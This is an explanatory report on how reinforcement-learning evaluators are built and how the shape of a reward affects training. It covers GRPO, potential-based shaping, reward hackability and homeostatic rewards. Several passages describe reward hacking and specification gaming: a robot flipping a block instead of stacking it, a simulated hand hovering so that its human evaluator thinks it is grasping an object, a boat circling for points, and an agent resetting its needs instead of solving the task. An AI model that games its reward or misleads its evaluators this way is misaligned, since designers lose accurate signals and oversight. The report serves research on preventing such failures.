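# Evaluator Design in Reinforcement Learning: Manual Work and the Effects of a Misshapen Target

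## Evaluators, targets and the shape of a score

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a score. The designer supplies an evaluator, a rule that turns whatever the system does into a number, rather than examples of correct behaviour. Training then changes the system to raise that number. People usually write evaluators by hand, one task at a time. Three claims about evaluators are easy to confuse but need separate evidence: that they take a lot of work to build, that they strongly affect what a trained system does, and that one specific mistake, measuring the right quantity but scoring it along the wrong curve, does harm of its own.

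### The training loop

Training repeats a short cycle. A policy, the rule by which the system (the agent) chooses its actions, produces some behaviour. For example, a robot controller drives the motors for a few seconds, or a language model writes an answer. The evaluator scores the behaviour, and an update then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, describe the same cycle in language-model training, where a task consists of a prompt and an evaluator called a grader, which scores attempts at the task.

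In robotics and games the evaluator commonly gives a number at every step. That number is the reward, and the agent's aim is a large total over the whole episode, known as the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of the same reward now. *Position*, a robot learning paper by Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), presents the training problem as a search for the policy with the highest expected value of this sum. Discounting matters much less for a language model, which usually gets a single score at the end of its answer.

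A high return shows only that the policy did well on the evaluator. A policy that exploits a flaw in the evaluator can look the same as one that has mastered the task. To tell them apart, the designer needs a task metric, a separate measure that isn't used in training. Park and colleagues judge a trained robot in a test environment without the aids that engineers added to help it learn. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on a deliberately flawed reward, then measured them on the reward they had defined as the true one.

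Many of the language-model experiments use one particular update rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the policy produces a group of attempts, 64 of them in the original work. The evaluator gives them scores r₁, r₂ and so on, and each attempt i then receives an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

*COPO* (2025) describes the rule as making attempts above the group average more likely and attempts below it less likely. Suppose one attempt in a group of four scores 1 and the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure gets about −0.6.

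The formula has two consequences for evaluator design. First, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that if every attempt in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, even if many of the attempts were wrong. Implementations such as *MDP-GRPO* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator, which avoids a division by zero but does not create a signal. Second, adding 5 to every score or doubling them all leaves the advantages unchanged, because subtracting the mean cancels the shift and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scaling. Under GRPO, the overall scale of the scores therefore hardly matters, but their shape, meaning the order of the attempts and the relative size of the gaps between them, matters a good deal.

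### What people decide in each kind of evaluator

The designer of a hand-written reward function decides which quantities to measure, how to turn each one into points, and how to weigh them against each other. Park and colleagues list the usual ingredients in robotics, including points for getting closer to a goal, for resembling a known good motion and for reaching unfamiliar states. One of their own scores, for a simulated four-legged robot, is the exponential of minus the distance to the command the robot should follow. A perfect match scores 1. The curve is nearly flat far from the command, so a small improvement there adds almost nothing to the score. A designer could have measured the same distance but chosen a curve with a different shape.

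Programming tasks mostly use unit tests, small programs that run the submitted code and check what it does. A person decides which behaviours to test, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a test suite checks only some of the many requirements in a program specification. The person also decides how to score partial success, so code that passes nine of ten tests could earn 0.9 or nothing.

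When no program can check the answer, designers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a second language model, the judge, applies to each attempt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way on medical and scientific questions. Language models wrote between 7 and 20 criteria per question and labelled each by importance. The researchers set the weights by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The judge answered yes or no on each criterion, and the reward was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. In a second version, the judge saw the whole list and gave one rating from 1 to 10, so people no longer set the weights but still chose the scale. This version gave the best results overall. The researchers found the weighted sum easier to interpret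 but harder to tune. They also note that a right-or-wrong check is a rubric with one criterion.

The remaining common form is a learned reward model, a network that predicts how good an answer is. Its training data typically consist of comparisons between answers to the same question, according to *DeepSeekMath*. People choose which answers to compare and who judges them, but training produces the curve that relates quality to score, so a designer cannot find a mistake in that curve by reading the evaluator. A learned reward model can still depend on hand-written rules. In some of the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, it was trained on data labelled by a correctness rule.

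### The features of shape

The shape of a score is the way it varies with what the evaluator measures. It has several features, and a designer can get any one of them wrong while getting the others right:

- Direction: whether the score rises or falls as the quantity grows.
- Peak: the level of the quantity at which the score is highest, if there is one short of the extremes.
- Curvature: whether each further unit adds more, the same or less than the unit before.
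- Bounds: the highest and lowest scores available.
- Thresholds: levels at which the score jumps, such as a pass mark.
- Fineness of grading: how many different scores the evaluator can give. A yes-or-no check has two, a rating from 1 to 10 has ten.
- Combination: the rule that makes one number out of several.

In homeostatic reinforcement learning, which is modeled on hunger and thirst, the score has a peak by construction. The agent has an internal level with an ideal set point, and its reward at each step is how much closer it has moved to that point. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) derives that, in such a model, a dose of a resource earns positive reward while the agent is short of it and negative reward once the agent has passed the set point. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) writes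 the general form as minus the distance from the set point raised to a power, and the power sets the curvature. Curvature matters most when outcomes are uncertain. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a reward concave in the size of the outcome, meaning that each further unit adds less, makes an agent averse to risk.

Combination rules deserve attention because a sum can let optional criteria outweigh an essential one. Under the weights of Gunjal and colleagues, an answer that meets four optional criteria but misses the essential one scores 1.2, while an answer that meets only the essential one scores 1.0. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation, and separates the choice of criteria from the choice of how to aggregate the verdicts. A sum also discards information. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from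 Item Response Theory* that quite different patterns of verdicts can add up to the same reward.

An evaluator can combine the same list of criteria in several ways other than a plain sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the whole score by zero if the answer breaks any hard constraint. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the score drops to zero if one essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two score at least 0.5 but less than 1.

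### A worked example

Suppose an agent chooses a dose x of a drug, from 0 to 20 units, and the right dose is 10. The target is the true value of a dose, −(x − 10)², so the harm grows with the square of the error in either direction. The table compares this target with three evaluators that all measure the dose without error.

| Dose | True value | Evaluator that pays x | Pass mark at 10 | Minus the distance from 10 |
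|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 5 | −25 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | −25 | 15 | 1 | −5 |
| 20 | −100 | 20 | 1 | −10 |

If the evaluator's score is simply the dose x, a competent learner will settle on a dose of 20, which has a true value of −100, the same as giving no drug. Up to 10 units, the evaluator and the target rank doses the same way, so a designer who watched only the early part of training, as the dose climbed from 2 to 8, would see no problem.

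The pass mark makes every dose from 10 to 20 equally good. If the policy's doses were spread evenly across that range, their average true value would be about −33. The pass mark can also push a policy past the right dose. Suppose the agent's doses scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 2. With the average at 10, only half the doses pass. Moving the average to 14 raises the pass rate to about 98 percent, so training favors the higher average even though the expected true value falls from −4 to −20. Under GRPO, a group of attempts that all fall short of 10 gets identical scores and therefore no learning signal.

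The last column has the right direction and peak and differs from the target only in curvature. It ranks any two certain doses in the same order as the target, but it may rank gambles differently. Compare a sure dose of 14 with a coin toss between 10 and 17. The sure dose has a true value of −16 and the toss has an average true value of −24.5, but their scores are −4 and an average of −3.5, so the evaluator ranks the toss higher. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines reward misspecification as a failure to preserve the true order of preference among outputs. By that definition, this evaluator is sound when each output leads to one definite dose, but it can lead to the wrong choice when outcomes are uncertain.

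### Errors of shape and other faults

The literature has no single name for these errors. Pan and colleagues sort misspecified rewards into misweighting (giving the right considerations the wrong relative importance), ontological errors (using a different measure for the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time) and errors of scope (measuring only part of the domain, such as highways but not local streets). None of the three concerns functional form. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* uses a broader term, "proxy error", for both omitted requirements and wrong assessments of the requirements an evaluator tries to measure. This report uses "shape misspecification" as a working term for measuring the right quantity but scoring it with the wrong functional form.

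The error may lack a name partly because its boundary depends on how one describes the quantity. The true value of a dose, multiplied out, is 20x − x² − 100. If 20x is seen as the drug's benefit and x² as its harm, an evaluator that scores a dose as x has left out the harm or given it a weight of zero, which is close to misweighting. It is also correct to say that the score has the wrong shape. That description is more useful when there is a single measured quantity and the designer already has a good reading of it, because the designer can then fix the evaluator by changing the formula, without needing a new instrument.

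Measuring the wrong quantity is a separate fault. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Changing how the reward varied with that height would not have distinguished a flipped block from a stacked one at the same height.

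An evaluator can also measure the right quantity inaccurately. If a meter shows every dose as 2 units lower than it is, an evaluator with a perfectly shaped peak at a reading of 10 will lead the agent to a dose of 12 and a true value of −4. Random error that averages to zero does less harm in this example because it lowers the expected score by the same amount at every dose. The best dose stays at 10, though learning gets noisier. Errors that the agent can cause are worse. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the human evaluator thought it was grasping the object.

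Tampering goes further, since the agent changes the evaluator or its inputs instead of doing the task. A well-shaped score does not prevent this, as Metoyer (2026) found with a homeostatic reward in *Satisfied, Not Solving*. In a small grid world, the agent earned reward for fetching a key and getting through a locked door to a goal, and additional reward for relieving three needs that built up over time. The relief it could collect was capped at 0.75 per episode. When Metoyer added an action that reset the needs to zero, 2 of 80 training runs learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without that action.

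The learner tampered even though solving the task would have yielded more reward. In calculations done after the experiments, Metoyer found that on every layout sampled, some route to the goal yielded a total reward above 0.75, so the best policy would still have solved the task, but the learner failed to find it. With a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset action, the learner solved the task again in every test run. Neither the peak nor the bound of the reward caused the failure, so changing either would have been the wrong fix.

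Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards so that the agent learns faster, such as points for each step towards a distant goal. Despite its name, it is different from the shape of a score. Park and colleagues use the broader term "environment shaping", which also covers the robot's sensors, actions and starting positions. Shaping rewards can cause problems of their own unless they take a special form known as potential-based. Krakovna and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which the designers added points for hitting green blocks along the course, and the agent went round in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race. A designer can fix this by removing the extra points. The evaluator that rewards every unit of the drug has no extra points to remove, and it leads to a dose of 20 however fast or slowly the agent learns.

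## What can be proved about changing a reward's shape

Proofs about reward functions mostly concern the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected score. They show fairly exactly which changes to a reward's shape can alter that policy. A real learner may behave differently, though. In Metoyer's grid world, the optimal policy still solved the task, but training failed to find it.

### Harmless changes

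In the simplest case, a single choice in which every option has one certain outcome, any strictly increasing transformation of the score leaves the best option unchanged. Whether the evaluator scores a positive quantity x as x, √x or x³, the option with the most x scores highest.

Applying an increasing function to each reward can change which route is best when the agent collects several rewards. Suppose one route gives rewards of 9 and 0, and another gives 4 and 4. The first route is better, with a total of 9 against 8. If the designer takes the square root of each reward, the totals become 3 and 4, and the second route has the higher total. Taking the square root of the total instead would have preserved the order.

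Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank, because it multiplies every policy's expected return by that number. This holds for any number of steps, whether or not outcomes are random. Adding a constant to every reward preserves the ranking only if the agent can't affect how long the episode lasts. In a maze where the agent loses 1 point per step, it should leave quickly. If the designer adds 2 to every reward, the agent gains 1 point per step and does better by staying inside.

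### Bonuses that cannot pay for going in circles

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can also add a large class of bonuses without changing the optimal policy. The designer first picks a potential Φ, which is any function that gives each state a number, such as minus the distance to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the bonus

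F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The bonus pays for a change in potential, so the agent gives back what it gained when it retreats.

The proof rests on a sum that telescopes, as Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Over an episode that starts in s₀, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

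In the discounted sum of bonuses, γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. The total bonus is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy.

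An ordinary bonus for progress lacks this property. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example with a bicycle on a line of four states. Each step loses 1 point, reaching the goal at the end earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. Riding one step forward and one step back then earns 3 in bonuses and loses 2 for the steps, a net gain of 1. With no discounting and enough time, repeating this earns more than the 100 points at the goal. If the designer instead gives the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a forward step still earns a bonus of 3 but a backward step loses 3, so the round trip loses 2 points overall, as it did before the designer added anything.

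The example simplifies a real experiment. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

Bahrpeyma notes that a potential-based bonus can still be positive on individual steps of a loop. With γ at 0.9, an agent that stays in a state with potential −10 earns a bonus of 1 at every step. But the discounted total is 10, the same as any other policy would receive starting from that state, so staying there has no advantage.

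The theorem has conditions that are easy to break in practice. If episodes end, the potential should be zero in every final state. Otherwise the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) rewards the agent for ending in one place instead of another, and a crash near the goal could receive more reward than a crash far from it. The potential may change during training, but each step must then subtract the old state's potential as it was when the agent left that state and add the new state's potential as it was when the agent arrived. If software stores old experience and later updates only one of these two terms, the potentials no longer cancel.

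Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make the optimal policy worse in some environment, unless the designer makes further assumptions about that environment. Such a reward may still be safe in the designer's own environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by characterizing the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

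A good potential helps the agent learn faster. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, the bonus has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with higher initial estimates for promising states. The designer can therefore give a potential any curvature, peak or threshold, but does not have this freedom with the task reward itself.

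### Curvature under chance and under a budget

Suppose an agent must choose between a sure 5 units of something and a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 11. The three evaluators below measure the amount without error, and none gives a larger amount a lower score than a smaller one.

| Score for an amount x | Sure 5 | Even chance of 0 or 11 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 5 | 5.5 | Gamble |
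| √x | 2.24 | 1.66 | Sure 5 |
| 1 if x is at least 10, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Gamble |

Under the square root, the gamble is worth the same as a sure 2.75 units, half its average. The pass mark favors the gamble because 5 units earn nothing, so the agent loses nothing by risking them. If the designer lowers the pass mark to 5, the sure option scores 1 and becomes the better choice.

A classical theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, restated in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), shows that a score whose average ranks all gambles correctly is unique up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant. Any other change to the score's shape reverses the order of some pair of gambles. This matters only if the agent ever faces such a pair.

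Curvature can also change the optimum when nothing is left to chance. Suppose an agent divides 10 units of effort between two goals with weights of 1.1 and 1. If it puts x units into the first, a linear evaluator pays 1.1x + (10 − x), which is largest at x = 10. The second goal gets nothing. A square-root evaluator pays 1.1√x + √(10 − x). At its maximum, an extra bit of effort is worth the same on either goal, so

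1.1/√x = 1/√(10 − x), which gives x = 12.1/2.21 ≈ 5.5

Curvature also affects how much an error in the weights matters. If the designer had set the first weight at 0.9, the linear evaluator would have moved all 10 units to the second goal, while the square-root evaluator would have moved about 1 unit. Misweighting, as Pan and colleagues call this kind of error, is therefore far more dangerous under a linear sum than under a concave one, at least when the weights are close.

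Choosing the wrong curve does more harm in one direction than the other here. If the target is the square-root sum and the designer uses the linear one, the agent achieves 3.48 out of a possible 4.70, a loss of 26 percent. The opposite mistake loses only about 4 percent, because the weights are nearly equal and almost any division is therefore nearly as good under the linear target. These losses depend on the weights. With weights of 3 and 1, either mistake loses between 5 and 7 percent.

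### Partial credit under GRPO

A reward's shape can also affect training through GRPO, which compares each attempt with its group. For example, scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 give each failure an advantage of about −0.58 and the success an advantage of about 1.73.

Suppose that all four attempts fail and the evaluator gives partial credit of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the advantages are −1, 1, 1 and −1. The group would have received the same advantages if two attempts had solved the task and two had earned nothing. The designer may have meant a difference of 0.2 as a small hint, but dividing by the standard deviation makes it count as much as the difference between full credit and none.

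When a group has only two different scores, the advantages depend only on which attempts get the higher score, not on the size of the gap. Grades of 0.30 and 0.32 would also give −1 and 1, apart from the effect of the small constant that implementations add to the denominator. If one of the attempts solves the task and the scores become 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1, the advantages become −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Training now discourages the partial answers that score 0.4, which it encouraged before.

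Partial credit therefore has the most influence on hard tasks, where every attempt fails. It gives the policy useful guidance that a pass/fail reward would not provide if it ranks failures by how close they are to a real solution. If it ranks them by something easier, such as how many simple tests the code passes, it pushes the policy equally hard in the wrong direction. Lowering the value of partial credit from 0.4 to 0.1 does not help while every attempt fails, because it changes how the failures compare only when the group includes a success.

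### A small reward for a means

A bonus for an intermediate step can do much more damage than its size suggests. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove this with an environment of three states, two actions ("move" and "stay") and these rules:

- The common state pays 0. "Move" takes the agent out of it with only a small probability ε at each step, so the agent spends a long time there.
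- The instrumental state comes next and pays −1. The agent can stay there as long as it likes or move on.
- The terminal state pays a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

The designer wants the highest average reward per step. The best policy always moves and averages ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), which is about 0.97 when ε is 0.01 and M is 100. The worst policy goes to the instrumental state and stays there, averaging −1.

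Suppose the designer, knowing that the instrumental state leads to the terminal state, gives it a reward of M/20 instead of −1. With the same numbers, this is 5 points, compared with 100 for the terminal state. Under the flawed reward, an agent that keeps moving now averages about 1.03, because it spends almost all its time waiting in the common state, while an agent that stays in the instrumental state averages 5. The optimal policy for the flawed reward is therefore the worst possible policy for the true one. This happens whenever the reward in the instrumental state is above roughly 0.99, which is less than a hundredth of the terminal reward.

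The general theorem covers rewards that mix up a state's immediate reward, r, with its value, V, which also counts the rewards the agent can expect afterwards. Up to scale and a constant, the flawed reward is (1 − β)r + βV, where β is the degree of confusion. For any fixed minimum degree above zero, the theorem gives the worst outcome whenever the prize M is large enough and the exit probability ε is small enough. The proof uses M above 9/β² and ε below β/3, which at a degree of 10 percent means M above 900 and ε below about 3 percent.

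These bounds are conservative. With ε at 0.01 and M at 100, applying the proof's condition directly to the example shows that a degree of just over 2 percent already produces the failure. Still, failure at such a slight degree depends on two properties of the environment that Marklund and colleagues identify: the agent cannot visit the high-reward state often, and it can linger in a state that has high value but gives well below the average reward. The theorem holds only for their three-state example, and they leave a general version to future work. They also expect real reward functions to mix means and ends in messier ways than their formula allows.

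The confusion can come from hand-written bonuses or from reward models learned from human choices. A person who compares two short clips of behavior may prefer the one that ends in a promising position, even if nothing good has happened yet. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way, but the learning method assumes they judge only the reward earned within the clip, then with unlimited comparisons of single steps the learned reward equals V plus a constant. The confusion is then complete, and the failure no longer requires an extreme prize. With ε at 0.01, any M above about 1.01 is enough. They point to an agent that Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained on a learned reward in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent stayed on the top rung of a ladder instead of going on to get a key.

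The shaping theorem suggests a remedy, which is to reward the change in V instead of its level. An agent that stays in the instrumental state then gets no bonus, because its V does not change. Marklund and colleagues cite a related result by Knox and colleagues (2024), who used the optimal advantage as the reward. The optimal advantage measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. Using it as the reward preserves the optimal policy because it equals the expected true reward plus a shaping bonus with V as the potential. However, Knox and colleagues found that agents did poorly in a set of test environments when the reward only approximated the optimal advantage.

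### When one reward can be hacked relative to another

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines hacking as a relation between two rewards. A proxy reward is hackable relative to a true reward, within a given set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return. If the set includes all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same expected return or both rank all policies identically.

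The result is so strict for a geometric reason. In a given environment, a policy can be described by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Its expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so each reward function defines one direction of steepest improvement in the space of frequencies. If two reward functions define different directions within the feasible region, some small change in behavior raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Some policy always makes this change, because stochastic policies fill the region without gaps.

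However, Skalse and colleagues also proved that pairs of rewards that are neither trivial nor equivalent can be unhackable when the set of policies is finite. In the dose example, an evaluator whose reward is minus the distance from the right dose ranks all fixed doses correctly, so it is unhackable among policies that always give the same dose. It becomes hackable once a policy may choose between two doses by coin toss.

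Hackability in this sense is weak evidence of harm. A reward is hackable if a bad switch exists, however small the loss and whether or not training would ever make the switch. In the dose example, both rewards have the same optimal policy, which is to give 10 units. Nearly every reward that differs in shape from the target is hackable relative to it, so the useful questions are how large the loss is and how strongly the learner optimizes the reward.

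### Rewards with a set point

The standard model of homeostatic reward, in which the score peaks at a set point, comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, give its form. The agent has N internal quantities xᵢ with set points xᵢ*, and its "drive" measures how far it is from all of them:

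d(x) = (Σ |xᵢ* − xᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward for a step is the fall in drive, d(xₜ) − d(xₜ₊₁). The exponents n and m set the drive's curvature. An agent with two needs might have shortfalls of 4 and 0, or of 2 and 2. If both exponents are 1, the drive is 4 either way and the agent is indifferent. If n is 2 and m is 1, the drives are 16 and 8, so the agent prefers to spread its shortfall across both needs, much as maximizing the square-root sum spread the budget.

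Keramati and Gutkin proved that maximizing the discounted sum of these rewards is the same as minimizing the discounted sum of drives. Writing dₜ for the drive at step t and collecting terms gives a short derivation:

(d₀ − d₁) + γ(d₁ − d₂) + … = d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)

The agent can't change d₀, so it does best by keeping all later drives low. This reward closely resembles a shaping bonus with minus the drive as its potential, but it lacks the factor γ on the new state's potential. If a designer added that factor by mistake, the reward at each step would look almost the same, but the sum would equal d₀ for every policy and the agent would have no goal.

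The equivalence does not guarantee sensible behavior in every environment. In the original model, the reward has the right peak, but the internal state changes only when the agent acts, so the agent can reach its set point once and then do nothing. Laurencon and colleagues kept that peak but made the internal state drift on its own, as blood sugar falls between meals, so the agent has to keep acting.

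### Whether a scalar reward can express every goal

So far the target has been a number. Computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. If it is false, some targets have no correct reward shape.

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when it is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express the goal if and only if the preferences obey five axioms:

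- Completeness: the designer can compare any two gambles, if only to call them equal.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: a preference between A and B survives when each is mixed with the same C in the same proportion.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

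The first four axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. On their own they guarantee that a reward exists, but it may depend on the whole history. With the fifth axiom added, the reward no longer needs to depend on earlier history. The discount factor can vary from step to step, so the theorem covers more than the usual formula with one fixed γ.

A designer can often repair a goal that fails only the fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent whose goal is a high average return with low variance. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, which is better if the goal subtracts more than 2 points for each unit of variance. The right action then depends on the first reward, so the designer has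 to include that reward in the state.

Constraints on averages cause a more serious problem. A simple numerical example illustrates the argument of Bowling and colleagues. Suppose a forager has three plans and wants to get as much food as possible on average while keeping its average safety margin at or above zero.

| Plan | Food | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | −1 |
| Moderate | 4 | 0 |
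| Safe | 0 | 1 |

The moderate plan is better than the bold plan because the bold plan violates the constraint. The order reverses when each is mixed half and half with the safe plan. The bold mixture yields 5 units of food with a margin of 0, while the moderate mixture yields 2 units with a margin of 0.5. Both satisfy the constraint, and the bold mixture is better because it yields more food. This reversal violates the independence axiom. No expected reward can reproduce these preferences, because a reward that ranks the moderate plan above the bold plan must also rank the moderate mixture above the bold one.

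If a designer combines the two quantities by rewarding food plus a fixed number of points per unit of safety, no value of that number makes the half-and-half mixture the only best choice. At 5 points, the bold and safe plans both score 5, so the agent has no reason to mix them equally. At 4.9 it always chooses the bold plan, and at 5.1 it always chooses the safe one.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025) build an objection from this in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. They accept that several needs are not an obstacle in themselves, since a fixed drive function combines them into one number. But they argue that bodily limits act as minimum requirements, so a goal such as gathering food within a "survival budget" of risk is a constraint of the kind that violates independence. They also reject completeness for evolution as a whole, because species in different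 niches can't be ranked on a common scale.

Hamidi and Deacon do not dispute the theorem, and Bowling and colleagues themselves present constrained goals as violations of their axioms. The open issue is whether preferences that break the axioms should count as goals. For the designer of an evaluator, the wording of the constraint matters a good deal. A scalar reward can express a rule about what happens in each episode, such as a heavy penalty whenever body temperature passes a lethal limit, as an ordinary feature of its shape. But a cap on the average risk across episodes requires a method that handles the constraint separately from the reward.

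## Simulation experiments that compare reward functions

In a simulation, researchers can train the same agent many times under different reward functions and judge each result by a task metric they chose in advance. If the simulated world is small enough, they can also compute the optimal policy for each reward function and use it to check whether a bad result comes from the reward function or from the learning algorithm.

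### One edited number, two different failures

Jueng (2026) gives a simple example in *Q-Learning Lab*, a paper about a teaching tool. An agent starts in one corner of a 5 × 5 grid and earns 10 points for reaching the opposite corner. It loses 0.1 points for each ordinary step and normally loses 10 points for entering either of two pits, which ends the episode. The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. Jueng changes only the pit's reward, R.

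The nearest pit is four steps from the start and the goal is eight. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two routes are worth:

Pit: 0.95³R − 0.1(1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 0.857R − 0.285

Goal: 0.95⁷ × 10 − 0.1(1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) ≈ 6.380

They are equal when R is about 7.774. Above that value, the optimal policy is to walk into the pit.

When Jueng set R to 20, the pit was worth 16.86 and the agent went there in all ten training runs. With R at 5, the pit was worth only about 4.0, so the optimal policy was to go to the goal, but the agent again ended in a pit in all ten runs. The pit was close and ended the episode, so the agent rarely got far enough to discover what the goal was worth. The two failures look the same from the agent's behavior alone, and Jueng reports first mistaking the one at 5 for reward hacking. Better exploration could be enough to fix that failure, but the one at 20 requires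 a change to the reward.

The threshold also depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.8, it drops to about 3.8, so a pit reward of 5 now makes falling into the pit optimal. Changing a setting of the learning algorithm can therefore make a sound reward misspecified.

### Thousands of rewards in one small world

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested this dependence on a much larger scale, using a gridworld called Hungry Thirsty adapted from Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009). Food is in one corner and water is in another, and walls block some moves. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent can move, eat or drink. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and it is hungry again as soon as it goes a step without eating. At each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until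 it drinks at the water.

The task metric is the number of steps in which the agent is not hungry. Thirst doesn't count directly, but the agent must keep returning to the water to be able to eat.

Every reward in the study consists of four numbers, written [a, b, c, d], one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

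The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] is the task metric. Other rewards add points for quenching thirst or subtract points for hunger, which can help an agent learn faster. All of them use the same error-free readings of hunger and thirst and differ only in the points they assign. The experiment is therefore close to a test of the reward function's shape, although two yes-or-no readings leave little room to vary it.

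Booth and colleagues let each of the four numbers take one of nine values between −1 and 1. They removed rewards that obviously favored standing at the water, which left 5,196. They trained Q-learning agents on each remaining reward ten times, for 2,000 episodes each time, and added up the task metric over all of training. A high total therefore reflects both fast learning and good final behavior. They then changed either the discount factor or the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and trained all the agents again.

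They compared the resulting rankings of rewards using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of reward pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, apart from a correction for ties. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Booth and colleagues used only 107 rewards to compare Q-learning with the algorithms DDQN, A2C and PPO, because training neural networks takes longer. Practitioners had written these rewards by hand, and all encoded the task at least when the food and water were close together.

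| Settings compared | Number of rewards | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
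| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

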